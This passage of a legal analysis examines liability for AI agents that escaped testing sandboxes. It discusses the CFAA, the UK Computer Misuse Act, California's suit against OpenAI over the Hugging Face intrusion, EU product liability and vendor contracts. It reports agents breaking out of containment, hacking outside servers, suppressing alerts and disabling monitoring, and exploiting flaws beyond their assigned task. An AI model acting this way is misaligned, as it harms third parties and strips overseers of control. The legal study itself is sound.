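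On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he meant to stop people using their computers. The offence then covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of $1,000 or more. The Second Circuit held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. The judges noted that an earlier version had repeated the mental-state requirement before the words about damage, and that Congress had dropped the repetition in 1986. Under today's wording, Morris's conduct would probably fall under (a)(5)(B) or (C).

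Schneier's comparison to Morris works for the damage. Morris was convicted even though he caused far more damage than he expected and didn't pick out individual victims. The comparison fails for access. Morris designed his worm to enter strangers' computers by exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords, and he released it onto the network himself, whereas OpenAI had built a sandbox to keep its agents in.

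The judgment even helps OpenAI somewhat. To explain why Congress chose the word "intentionally", the judges quoted a Senate report saying that Congress wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Anthropic's testers could rely on the same passage because, although they set Claude to attack a company, they thought the company was imaginary and the machines were offline.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* is more forgiving of the worm, treating it as a lucky accident that helped institutions prepare for deliberate attacks. That may be good policy advice, but the article is too kind to Morris. It describes the worm as only an attempt to measure something, whereas the court found that he set out to exploit security holes and made the program hard to detect.

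### A botched Porsche update and the right to sue

Cohen and colleagues also rely on *Bowen v. Porsche Cars, N.A., Inc* (2021), a civil case. Kent Bowen complained that a software update, sent by satellite radio in May 2020, had made the communications unit in his 2011 Porsche restart almost continuously and drain the battery. Porsche asked a federal court in Georgia to dismiss the claim, arguing, among other things, that Bowen had not shown the company meant to access the unit. The judge let the CFAA claim go ahead. According to Seyfarth's *Computers on Wheels* (2021), he held that the access need only "not be a careless or inadvertent mistake", and that it was enough for Bowen to allege that Porsche had sent the update or helped to send it.

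The ruling decided only whether the case could continue. Porsche promised evidence that it could not update the units remotely, but no court weighed it. In January 2023 the owners' lawyers asked for approval of a settlement under which Porsche would pay up to $7,500 per car for repairs, according to Seyfarth's *Computers on Wheels* (2023). The case also resembles *Morris* more than it resembles the Hugging Face intrusion. By Bowen's account, Porsche meant to reach his car and broke it by accident. OpenAI had no plan to reach Hugging Face's servers, so if a judge rules that the law does not cover careless access, it would not cover the conduct OpenAI would admit to.

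Bowen could sue because section 1030(g) gives the victims of a violation a civil claim against the violator. It has several conditions:

- The defendant must have violated the Act, so a victim still has to prove intentional access, though only to the lower standard of civil cases.
- The conduct must involve one of five kinds of harm. The usual one is at least $5,000 of loss within a year, and a victim who relies on that alone can recover only economic damages.
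- The victim must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.
- The claim can't be for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware or software.

Courts disagree about how broadly to count losses. Seyfarth reports that in 2022 a federal judge in California dismissed a similar claim about car batteries, partly because the owners complained about the batteries' lost value and had not paid to restore anything. Hugging Face paid for repairs and forensic work, so it could probably meet the $5,000 threshold. It has decided not to sue, but would have until about July 2028 to change its mind.

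The last condition complicates Cohen and colleagues' suggestion that victims might seek damages on a theory of "recklessness or foreseeability". A victim who says that OpenAI should have foreseen the escape is alleging carelessness, and perhaps careless software design, which Congress specifically excluded from these claims. Ordinary negligence law may suit such a victim better.

### The same gap in the UK

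The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* raises much the same difficulty. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The intent need not be directed at a particular computer, so someone who released a worm like Morris's could not defend himself by saying he didn't know where it would go, but he must have intended to gain unauthorised access to some computer.

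In its commentary *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that OpenAI had the intent that section 1 requires. It suggests that the law may not cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system that can cause this kind of harm.

Section 3, which the commentary doesn't discuss, leaves open the gap that Mishcon de Reya found under section 1. It punishes unauthorised acts by someone who is reckless about whether they will impair a computer, with up to ten years in prison. Doing an act includes causing it to be done, so a company could not defend itself simply by saying that its agent did it. However, the person must know at the time that the act is unauthorised, and recklessness is enough only for the harm. The act could be starting the test, which OpenAI was entitled to do on its own machines, or running commands on Hugging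 Face's servers, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about. The more serious offence in section 3ZA, for risking grave damage to such things as health services or the economy, also requires the person to know that the act is unauthorised.

Another section makes it a crime to supply a program believing that somebody is likely to use it for one of these offences. It might apply to a developer that sells an agent to people it believes are criminals. It is less useful when an agent acts alone, because there may be no offence for the program to assist unless a person has the necessary state of mind.

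### What a company knows when no one person does

The knowledge requirement is especially hard to apply to a large company, because several teams may each hold some of the facts, as seems to have happened with the three warnings at OpenAI. Some people there had probably also seen a relevant warning in print. The blogger seldo points out in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that the paper that introduced ExploitGym in May had OpenAI staff among its sixteen authors. In the paper's experiments, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 of them didn't count because it had used a flaw other than the assigned one. That is very different from attacking another company, but it shows that agents ignored the limits of this task.

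US courts sometimes combine what different employees know and treat it as the company's knowledge. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that if two employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew both parts. This reasoning is attractive because a company could otherwise protect itself by keeping its departments from talking to each other. Other courts have been more reluctant to establish a guilty intention this way. English courts have traditionally considered what a company's most senior people knew and intended, although Parliament has begun to widen that rule.

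Pooling employees' knowledge would help a prosecutor show that OpenAI as a whole knew its agents were dangerous. It would not readily establish intentional access, because if no employee meant to enter Hugging Face, there is no intention to pool. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports the state's allegations of repeated losses of control and missed warnings. Even if California proves them, they will be much stronger evidence of what OpenAI should have expected than of what it intended.

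Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved the test whenever a test calls for weaker safeguards. They think a documented analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. It can also be the prosecution's best evidence. If the file shows that an engineer warned about the package server and a manager approved the test anyway, nobody can say that the risk went unnoticed. A company should still keep the record, because writing it makes somebody consider the risk while there is time to change the test.

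### The executive order and the absence of charges

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June, seven weeks before OpenAI's admission. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA, and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud, against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". That includes using agents to obtain data unlawfully, if somebody then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

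The order changes priorities but not the crimes themselves, since only Congress can remove the word "intentionally" from the CFAA. Its language also fits someone who uses AI to commit a crime better than it fits a laboratory whose experimental AI escapes its controls. The section is titled "Protection Against Criminal Actors", and people who "utilize" or "employ" something normally do so for a purpose. Cohen and colleagues therefore go too far in suggesting that the order and the incidents have created legal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the instruction on prosecutions as ongoing, with no due date, while most of the order's other tasks had deadlines of 30 or 60 days.

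As of early December 2026, no federal prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI, Anthropic or any of their employees over these intrusions, and the Justice Department doesn't seem to have announced that it won't. Other officials have acted without using the criminal law. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August in a consumer protection investigation, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive with questions. California brought a civil suit in November.

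Prosecutors' silence is weak evidence of what the law means. They generally have five years to bring federal charges, and they often investigate in secret. They may also have doubts about a case in which the victim has chosen not to sue and the potential defendant disclosed much of the evidence itself. The difficulty of proving that the access was intentional would be reason enough to hesitate, but nobody outside the Justice Department can tell whether that is why they haven't acted.

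### The next company

Mishcon de Reya expects the next organisation in OpenAI's position to find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences, because the Hugging Face intrusion attracted so much attention. Anthropic could say that its own incidents, which began in April, came first. A company that ran a hacking test in the autumn with the monitors off and a route to the internet could hardly claim that it was unaware of the danger. The warning also applies to companies that never test hacking, because the agent in the Medicare breach was only supposed to be researching health spending.

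This matters most where liability depends on carelessness or recklessness, including in negligence suits. It matters less under the CFAA and the Computer Misuse Act, because a company can foresee a break-in without intending one. There may be an exception in extreme cases, because criminal courts sometimes treat people as intending a result they knew was virtually certain. A laboratory would be close to that point if it kept restarting the same test after its agents had broken into strangers' servers each time, because its staff would by then know what they were causing.

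Legislators could close the gap by making it a crime to run an agent while consciously disregarding a serious risk that it will break into other people's computers. The offence would cover recklessness about the access itself, which neither statute does now. The main arguments for it are that victims suffer the same intrusion whether or not anybody wanted it, and that fear of prosecution might have made someone at OpenAI ask more questions on 7 July.

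A broad offence might deter developers from testing how dangerous their models are, and prosecutors have used the CFAA harshly before. According to Above the Law, Aaron Swartz faced 13 felony counts for downloading academic articles in bulk, although he was entitled to read them. A narrower offence might apply only to someone who learns that a test's agents have got out and resumes the test without first establishing how. It would not cover someone honestly surprised by the first escape. Proving it would require evidence of who approved the restart and what they had been told, which OpenAI has not made public.

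## Lawsuits and investigations by US authorities

A state can bring a civil case against a company over an intrusion without proving that anyone there had a guilty mind. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed such a case against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He told a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal).

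Anscombe had taken much the same view in August, but he wrote that "we" need to take responsibility, whereas Bonta named one company, OpenAI. The defendants are OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, and OpenAI Group PBC, which runs it. The state also listed 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that let it add people or companies later, but it has not yet named any individual.

### What California alleges

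The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges its facts "based on information and belief", which means that the state believes they are true but can't vouch for all of them first-hand. No court has tested them. OpenAI is unlikely to dispute some of them, such as the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the investigators it invited in published the same figure. Others depend on documents that only OpenAI holds.

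The filing runs to 31 pages, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring customers and the public that the safeguards were in place. It blames a culture of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. One badly run test isn't enough to prove that, so the state will need emails, budgets or testimony.

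The state says OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI's own disclosure page listed 19 incidents in mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, and OpenAI may have discovered more cases in between, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI hid the rest. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which may have led some listeners to picture 80 attacks of that size. But "lost control" could cover an agent that opened a forbidden web page as well as one that broke into a company, and without a list, outsiders can't tell how many incidents were serious.

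The state also alleges attacks on code databases, informational websites, OpenAI's own infrastructure and foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". If the last item refers to the Australian Medicare portal, the state's description sounds worse than that of OpenAI, which said it found no evidence that its agent had reached patient-level records.

The state also alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. This conflicts with OpenAI's August report, which traces the discovery to an alert from the company's own monitoring on 19 July. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion first in both accounts. But the state relies on its version to show that OpenAI's monitoring had failed, so it may have to explain where that version came from.

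### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice was fraudulent, the state has to show that it was likely to deceive members of the public. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive them or that anyone lost money.

If the marketplace told its sellers that a person checks every large batch of refunds, but the agent paid them without human review, the state could sue over that false statement even before any lorry overturned. It would not need to explain why the agent misread the courier's email.

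This makes deception the simpler part of California's case, because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, also reports the allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks. OpenAI has already acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the July tests.

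OpenAI could reply that a safety policy is a plan rather than a promise to customers, or that people who use ChatGPT to write letters don't choose it for the quality of its research sandboxes. Courts generally ask how a reasonable consumer would understand a statement, so the exact wording matters a great deal. For example, OpenAI could defend "we monitor our models" more easily than "we monitor every test".

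California courts have used more than one standard for whether a practice is "unfair". A common one weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Under that standard, the state could win even if OpenAI had never made a misleading statement, but OpenAI could also argue that its tests do some good.

### Public nuisance

Public nuisance is an old claim that governments first used against things like blocked roads and polluted rivers. California has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, affecting a whole community or a considerable number of people. It does not have to show that OpenAI wanted to cause harm.

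State courts have interpreted public nuisance broadly. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld, in part, a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, when they knew it was hazardous. The case helps Bonta because the companies' knowledge mattered and because the court could order them to pay for removing the danger. But his own case is weaker in that lead paint was on the walls of a very large number of homes, while the known victims of OpenAI's agents are a fairly short list of organisations.

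The state therefore relies heavily on what might happen next. It says that any product or service that depends on a computer or the internet could be at risk. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reports that the feared targets include power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions. The state also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Their warning is a prediction about rapidly improving AI in general, and it has little bearing on whether the July tests interfered with anybody's rights.

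Judges can act against a threatened nuisance, but usually not if the danger is speculative. The state may do better with a more modest argument. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release announcing the suit, California Attorney General Bonta's office objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. Organisations that have to rebuild servers or buy new defences bear that cost now, even if no hospital ever loses power. The state would still have to show that enough organisations are affected, and that OpenAI's tests caused the expense when ordinary crime already gives everyone a reason to buy defences.

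### The argument that the attack was foreseeable

The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that a reasonable company would have expected an attack on somebody else's computers. It says OpenAI knew its models could find new flaws, break through defences and take deceptive or destructive steps to finish a task, but removed protections from them and tested them without proper oversight in an environment they could exploit. It also says the company "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

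The state can easily prove that OpenAI knew about the general danger, because OpenAI has been writing about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But knowing that AI can help attackers is different from knowing that a particular sandbox will fail. Quoting such warnings in lawsuits may also lead developers to publish fewer of them. OpenAI's decision to give a hacking task to a model it had trained to be highly persistent is better evidence, because it is much more specific than a blog post about cyber risk.

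The state describes the test conditions without distinguishing the reduced refusals, which served the test, from the missing monitors. It would do better to focus on the monitors, because their absence did not serve the test.

"Ignored or missed" also covers two different failures. Ignoring a sign means understanding it and carrying on, which supports the allegation that OpenAI acted "knowingly", while missing it is at most careless. The decision to restart the tests on 7 July falls somewhere between the two, because staff knew that agents had taken over a server but may not have seen any danger to outsiders. OpenAI's admission that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response helps the state prove carelessness more than knowledge.

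The conclusion is still fairly convincing. OpenAI had just watched agents take over one of its own servers, so it could have expected them to try somebody else's, even if nobody could have predicted that they would reach 41 of Hugging Face's. Neither claim formally requires foreseeability, unlike negligence, which the state's complaint does not include. The argument is meant to make OpenAI's conduct look unreasonable and to pre-empt the defence that the agents' behaviour was a freak event.

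### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that California seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading labs had recognised. He said the company takes misalignment seriously and has made an extensive effort to understand it, pointing to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misbehaving agents (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

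The objection about fairness has some merit. Bonta has announced no suit against Anthropic, although its models broke into three organisations during tests. Weak monitoring is also common in the industry. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. But an entire industry can be careless, and the objection could hurt OpenAI in court. If every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

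### Better defences

OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, and its lawyers can argue that the agents escaped through flaws in another company's software that nobody knew about. This is a good answer to the claim that the environment was obviously unsafe in June. It is much weaker for the period after 5 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had found a way out and resumed testing two days later. A careful company also plans for flaws it hasn't found yet, which is one purpose of monitoring.

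OpenAI might also argue that no one told the agents to attack anyone, so their hacking broke the chain of causation between the company's conduct and the harm. A court may similarly decide that a burglar, not a landlord's broken lock, caused a loss, unless the landlord should have expected a burglary. The comparison is poor because a burglar is a separate person whom the victim can sue, whereas OpenAI built the agents and supplied their computing time. California law also bars a developer from defending itself simply by saying that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

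The limited harm is probably OpenAI's best defence to the nuisance claim. The only customer content the agents reached at Hugging Face was five datasets, and no one has reported a power cut or a closed hospital. The state can reply that the public was lucky, and that the number of incidents matters as well as their size. That reply would be stronger if the state could show how many of the 80 incidents affected anybody outside OpenAI. The defence is weaker against the deception claim, because a misleading promise about safety can break the law even if nobody gets hurt.

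Safety testing also helps governments and customers learn what a model can do before its release. If a judgment made such tests legally dangerous, companies might run fewer of them, or only tests that are unlikely to find anything. A court that weighs harm against usefulness should take that seriously. But the state objects to testing without adequate safeguards, and OpenAI could have learned the same things with the monitors switched on.

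### What the state wants from the court

Bonta is asking for civil penalties, the surrender of profits from the practices he challenges, and an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. Barmann reports that Bonta also wants monetary damages, but the title of the complaint lists civil penalties, which punish the defendant rather than compensate anyone for a loss.

According to Headwaters Wire, the penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each misleading statement that reached a Californian, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under the state's consumer laws, after the trial judge had counted the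 company's deceptive marketing messages about pelvic mesh implants as violations.

Profits may be harder to calculate. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that was never for sale, so OpenAI earned nothing from it directly. The state would have to connect sales of other products to the safety promises it says were misleading.

The order could matter more than the money. OpenAI has promised to pause activity after certain alerts and to decide in advance who may approve a restart, but it can drop those promises whenever it likes. If a judge wrote them into an order, OpenAI could be punished for contempt of court if it broke them. The judge would need to word the order carefully, because one that required a particular monitoring tool might soon be out of date.

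OpenAI can say that it has already fixed the problem, which would weaken the case for an order. Bonta anticipated this and, Boone reports, cited OpenAI's own disclosure from early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. According to Headwaters Wire, OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing training of its most capable models, and the pause ended on 1 October. A six-day pause may not reassure a judge who wants to know what changed, though it isn't evidence of carelessness by itself.

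### The alleged obstruction

In September, Bonta's office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of that month it served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued less than seven weeks later. It alleges that OpenAI supplied only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

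Pusateri says that OpenAI has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can attend every meeting and still hand over very little. OpenAI did supply the figure of 80, which is among the most damaging facts in the case. It may also have had good reasons to withhold some material, because transcripts of its agents can contain victims' data or descriptions of unfixed flaws. The redactions are harder to understand, because somebody outside OpenAI had already received those messages. They make sense mainly if they protect victims' identities.

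The suit cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws, with no separate claim for obstruction. But suing gives the state stronger ways to get evidence, because its lawyers can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. They could ask who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person had been told, which METR's investigators could not establish. OpenAI might settle first, and could then pay without admitting anything or publishing the answers.

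Bonta also has an interest in stressing that OpenAI misled everyone. His office spent about a year and a half examining OpenAI's restructuring plans. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". If OpenAI's safety practices were as bad as he now alleges, some people will ask whether those concessions were strong enough.

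Bonta's weekly newsletter of 22 November repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By early December, OpenAI did not seem to have formally answered the complaint, and the court did not seem to have ruled. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's answer may not be due until mid-December or later.

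### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

In the summer, Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday had joined a coalition of 15 states that wrote to OpenAI asking for more transparency, according to City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026). The letter can't compel OpenAI to reply. Alabama issued a subpoena the same month in a consumer protection investigation, and a court can order OpenAI to comply if it ignores the subpoena.

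The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* mistakenly describes an experimental OpenAI model as "released". Most of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model. The mistake matters because consumer protection law applies more easily to a product on sale than to an internal experiment, so a state that wants to use it needs to point to something OpenAI told its customers.

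Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the intrusion, over harm it says ChatGPT does to users. The Florida Attorney General also combines a consumer protection claim with an allegation of public nuisance, but unlike California, he wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Suing an executive makes it harder for a company to treat a penalty as a business expense, though the state then has to show what the executive personally did. At least eight states have now sued OpenAI over its chatbot, according to Boone. Those suits are about what ChatGPT told people, so they can't settle who is liable when an agent breaks into a server. But they may show sooner how far judges will let a state apply nuisance law to software.

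The attorneys general of Pennsylvania, Alabama and Florida are Republicans, and Bonta is a Democrat. Their agreement that OpenAI has something to explain is therefore more convincing than agreement among political allies would be, although all four can gain votes by challenging an unpopular company.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the closest federal equivalent of California's consumer law. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A separate rule covers deception. Neither rule requires the FTC to prove that a company intended harm, so it could bring a case without deciding whether an agent acted independently. The FTC would look at what the company behind the agent did, since an agent doesn't run a business or make promises to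 customers. The injury requirement would be harder to meet after the Hugging Face intrusion, because consumers seem to have suffered little direct harm.

### Why Hugging Face didn't sue

Hugging Face had the most obvious reason to sue, but Clement Delangue instead asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing resources for cyber defences and for details of the hack that the whole industry could study.

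Delangue's request makes commercial sense. A court would normally award Hugging Face only the losses it could prove, and its repairs and forensic work probably cost far less than $100 million. A lawsuit could also take years, whereas better security is useful immediately. OpenAI's lawyers would have searched Hugging Face's records, including those about the shared credential with full administrator rights, and argued that Hugging Face should bear part of the loss. OpenAI was also a customer, and Delangue had more to gain from a large company that was embarrassed and wanted to make amends than from one preparing its defence.

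Hugging Face can accept computing time in return for dropping the matter, which would leave undecided whether OpenAI was at fault. Such a deal would not help the Hugging Face users whose login tokens the agents exploited, and it would not bind OpenAI the next time it ran a test. Delangue's request for the details was unusually public-spirited, and another victim might have taken the money and agreed to keep quiet.

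Many victims are in a weaker position. Services Australia didn't know about the break-in until OpenAI told it. The owner of the cryptocurrency wallet may still not know who spent the money. A marketplace seller who lost $100 is unlikely to hire a lawyer over it.

An attorney general can act for people like these and doesn't need a commercial relationship with the company afterwards. But he chooses which cases to bring and can investigate only what he hears about. Bonta began with an intrusion that Hugging Face had itself detected and disclosed. If he wins, any civil penalties will go to state and county funds, and Hugging Face will still have to pay for its own repairs unless OpenAI agrees to help.

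## Statutes, contracts and insurance that assign the loss in advance

Courts decide who pays for damage long after it happens, and only if somebody sues. Legislators, contract lawyers and insurers try to decide this beforehand. Under their rules, whether a company has to pay may not depend on how careful it was.

### The excuse that California removed

California Civil Code section 1714.46 bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule, which lawyers usually call AB 316 after the bill that introduced it, took effect on 1 January 2026.

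Air Canada made the best-known attempt at this defence. In 2022 the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and awarded Moffatt $812.02. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for senators before they voted, cites the case and concedes that no defendant was known to have won with the argument.

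AB 316 therefore bans a defence that was already failing. The ban still has some value, because victims no longer have to pay lawyers to argue against that defence, and judges cannot start accepting it as agents become more independent.

Defendants can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can point to the fault of any other person or entity. Senators added wording to clarify this in September 2025. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that judges would otherwise refuse to hear any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) points out that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, and quotes a supporter of the bill who wished that it went further.

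If the marketplace's sellers sued over their $40,000, AB 316 would stop the marketplace from arguing that the agent caused the loss and the company did not. The marketplace could still argue that no careful company would have expected an email about one lorry to produce 400 refunds. A competent lawyer will turn the first argument into the second, so AB 316 leaves the foresight gap open. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The prohibition has one useful side effect. An agent is presumably neither a person nor an entity, so a defendant who wants to share the blame has to name somebody whom the victim could sue.

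### Europe's rules for defective software

The European Union has gone further for a smaller group of victims. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

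The new rules cover products first supplied or put to use in the EU after 8 December 2026. The directive originally set the cutoff as after 9 December, but the old directive covers only products marketed before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) closed this gap.

Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. A victim in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait, because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it becomes national law.

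"Product" now includes software, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds a shopping assistant around another firm's model and the model is the defective part, the victim can claim against both companies. A business also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it to use.

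The directive also covers products that change after they are sold, and it requires judges to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software, or a missing safety update, that was still under its control. The maker of Matthias's learning lift would find it much harder to avoid liability under the directive than in his article.

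Victims get a good deal of help with proof:

- Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

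The company can rebut each presumption, but the rules still suit cases involving agents, because the company usually holds the transcripts and the victim may have only a wiped disk. The manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes a victim on the grounds that a hacker contributed to the damage, and it can't exclude its liability by contract.

A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. This is a narrow version of the foresight gap, because a company cannot rely on its own staff's surprise if researchers elsewhere had already described the problem. Countries may keep or introduce exceptions to this defence, within limits.

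The greatest weakness is the narrow list of harms. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. Property used only for work and data used for professional purposes don't count. Somebody whose agent deletes the family photographs has a claim, but Hugging Face and PocketOS would not, because both are companies and the systems affected were professional. The marketplace's sellers lost money from their business balances, which isn't a listed harm either.

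California's rule covers almost any kind of harm, but the victim has to prove everything. Europe's directive makes proof easier but covers few of the losses that agents have caused so far. When an agent costs a business money, who bears the loss usually depends on a contract.

### What software vendors promise

In contracts for business software, vendors tend to disclaim most promises about how well the product will work and exclude liability for lost profits and other indirect losses. They also tend to cap any remaining liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

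Some contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from a particular kind of claim. AI developers commonly indemnify business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but that doesn't cover a customer's loss when an agent deletes its database. Customers often indemnify the developer in return against claims that arise from how they use the product. If a seller sued the developer, the marketplace, as the customer, might then have to pay the developer's legal bills.

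Under its contracts, the deployer may owe its customers the full amount of their losses but be able to recover only a year's fees from its supplier. The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko thinks the company operating an agent is usually the one left liable. The insurer Chubb similarly warns risk managers that organisations may be held responsible because they authorised an AI system and relied on it, even where the vendor played a role in the failure. Chubb has a commercial interest in giving this warning because it sells cover, but the warning follows fairly directly from the contracts.

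Courts commonly refuse to enforce liability caps for fraud or deliberate harm, and in some places for gross negligence. A cap also binds only the people who agreed to it. If an agent breaks into a stranger's server, the stranger can sue the developer for the full loss, but will have to prove that the developer was at fault.

Vendors have a reasonable argument for liability caps in contracts between businesses. A company that earns $60,000 a year from a customer can't sensibly guarantee everything that customer does, and without a cap it would have to charge far more. But the argument depends on the customer having been able to bargain for better terms. A bank probably can, but a firm the size of PocketOS usually has to accept the standard terms or find another vendor, whose terms are likely to be similar.

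### Why the cloud industry's answer fits badly

Cloud providers faced a milder version of this problem years ago. Many early customers assumed that a provider holding their data was also responsible for protecting it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), Amazon was especially active in correcting this assumption. Under the shared-responsibility model, the provider secures the cloud itself and customers secure what they put in it.

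If the marketplace rents storage for its sellers' records, the provider has to guard the building and fix flaws in the storage software, while the marketplace has to choose who can open the files. If a marketplace employee accidentally makes the records public, the mistake is clearly the marketplace's, because the storage system worked as configured.

The 400 mistaken refunds are much harder to place on one side of such a line. They resulted from the developer's training, the marketplace's instructions, the payment company's tools and an email from a courier, each of which may have been acceptable by itself. Agents also choose their own route, as PocketOS's coding agent did when it used a token it had found. A diagram assigning one layer to each company would not have shown that route.

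SiliconANGLE argues that the industry now needs "shared accountability", an agreement that settles what each company may do, which of them can stop an agent, who keeps the evidence and who bears the cost. Most of these terms are sensible to put in a contract, but the cost is harder to settle because a vendor has little reason to give up its liability cap, even if the parties agree on who holds the logs. Under the cloud's shared responsibility model, a provider that fails at its own part often owes its customer only a credit against future bills.

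Some of the old model still works. The deployer can remain responsible for permissions, passwords and backups. The marketplace, for example, decides whether its agent runs under a supervisor's login, and the developer usually cannot tell. But bad decisions that fall within the agent's permissions need a new rule.

### What insurers exclude and what they cover

A deployer that can't pass the loss to its vendor may try to pass it to an insurer. Coverage depends on the type of policy the deployer bought and how the insurer has changed the policy's wording.

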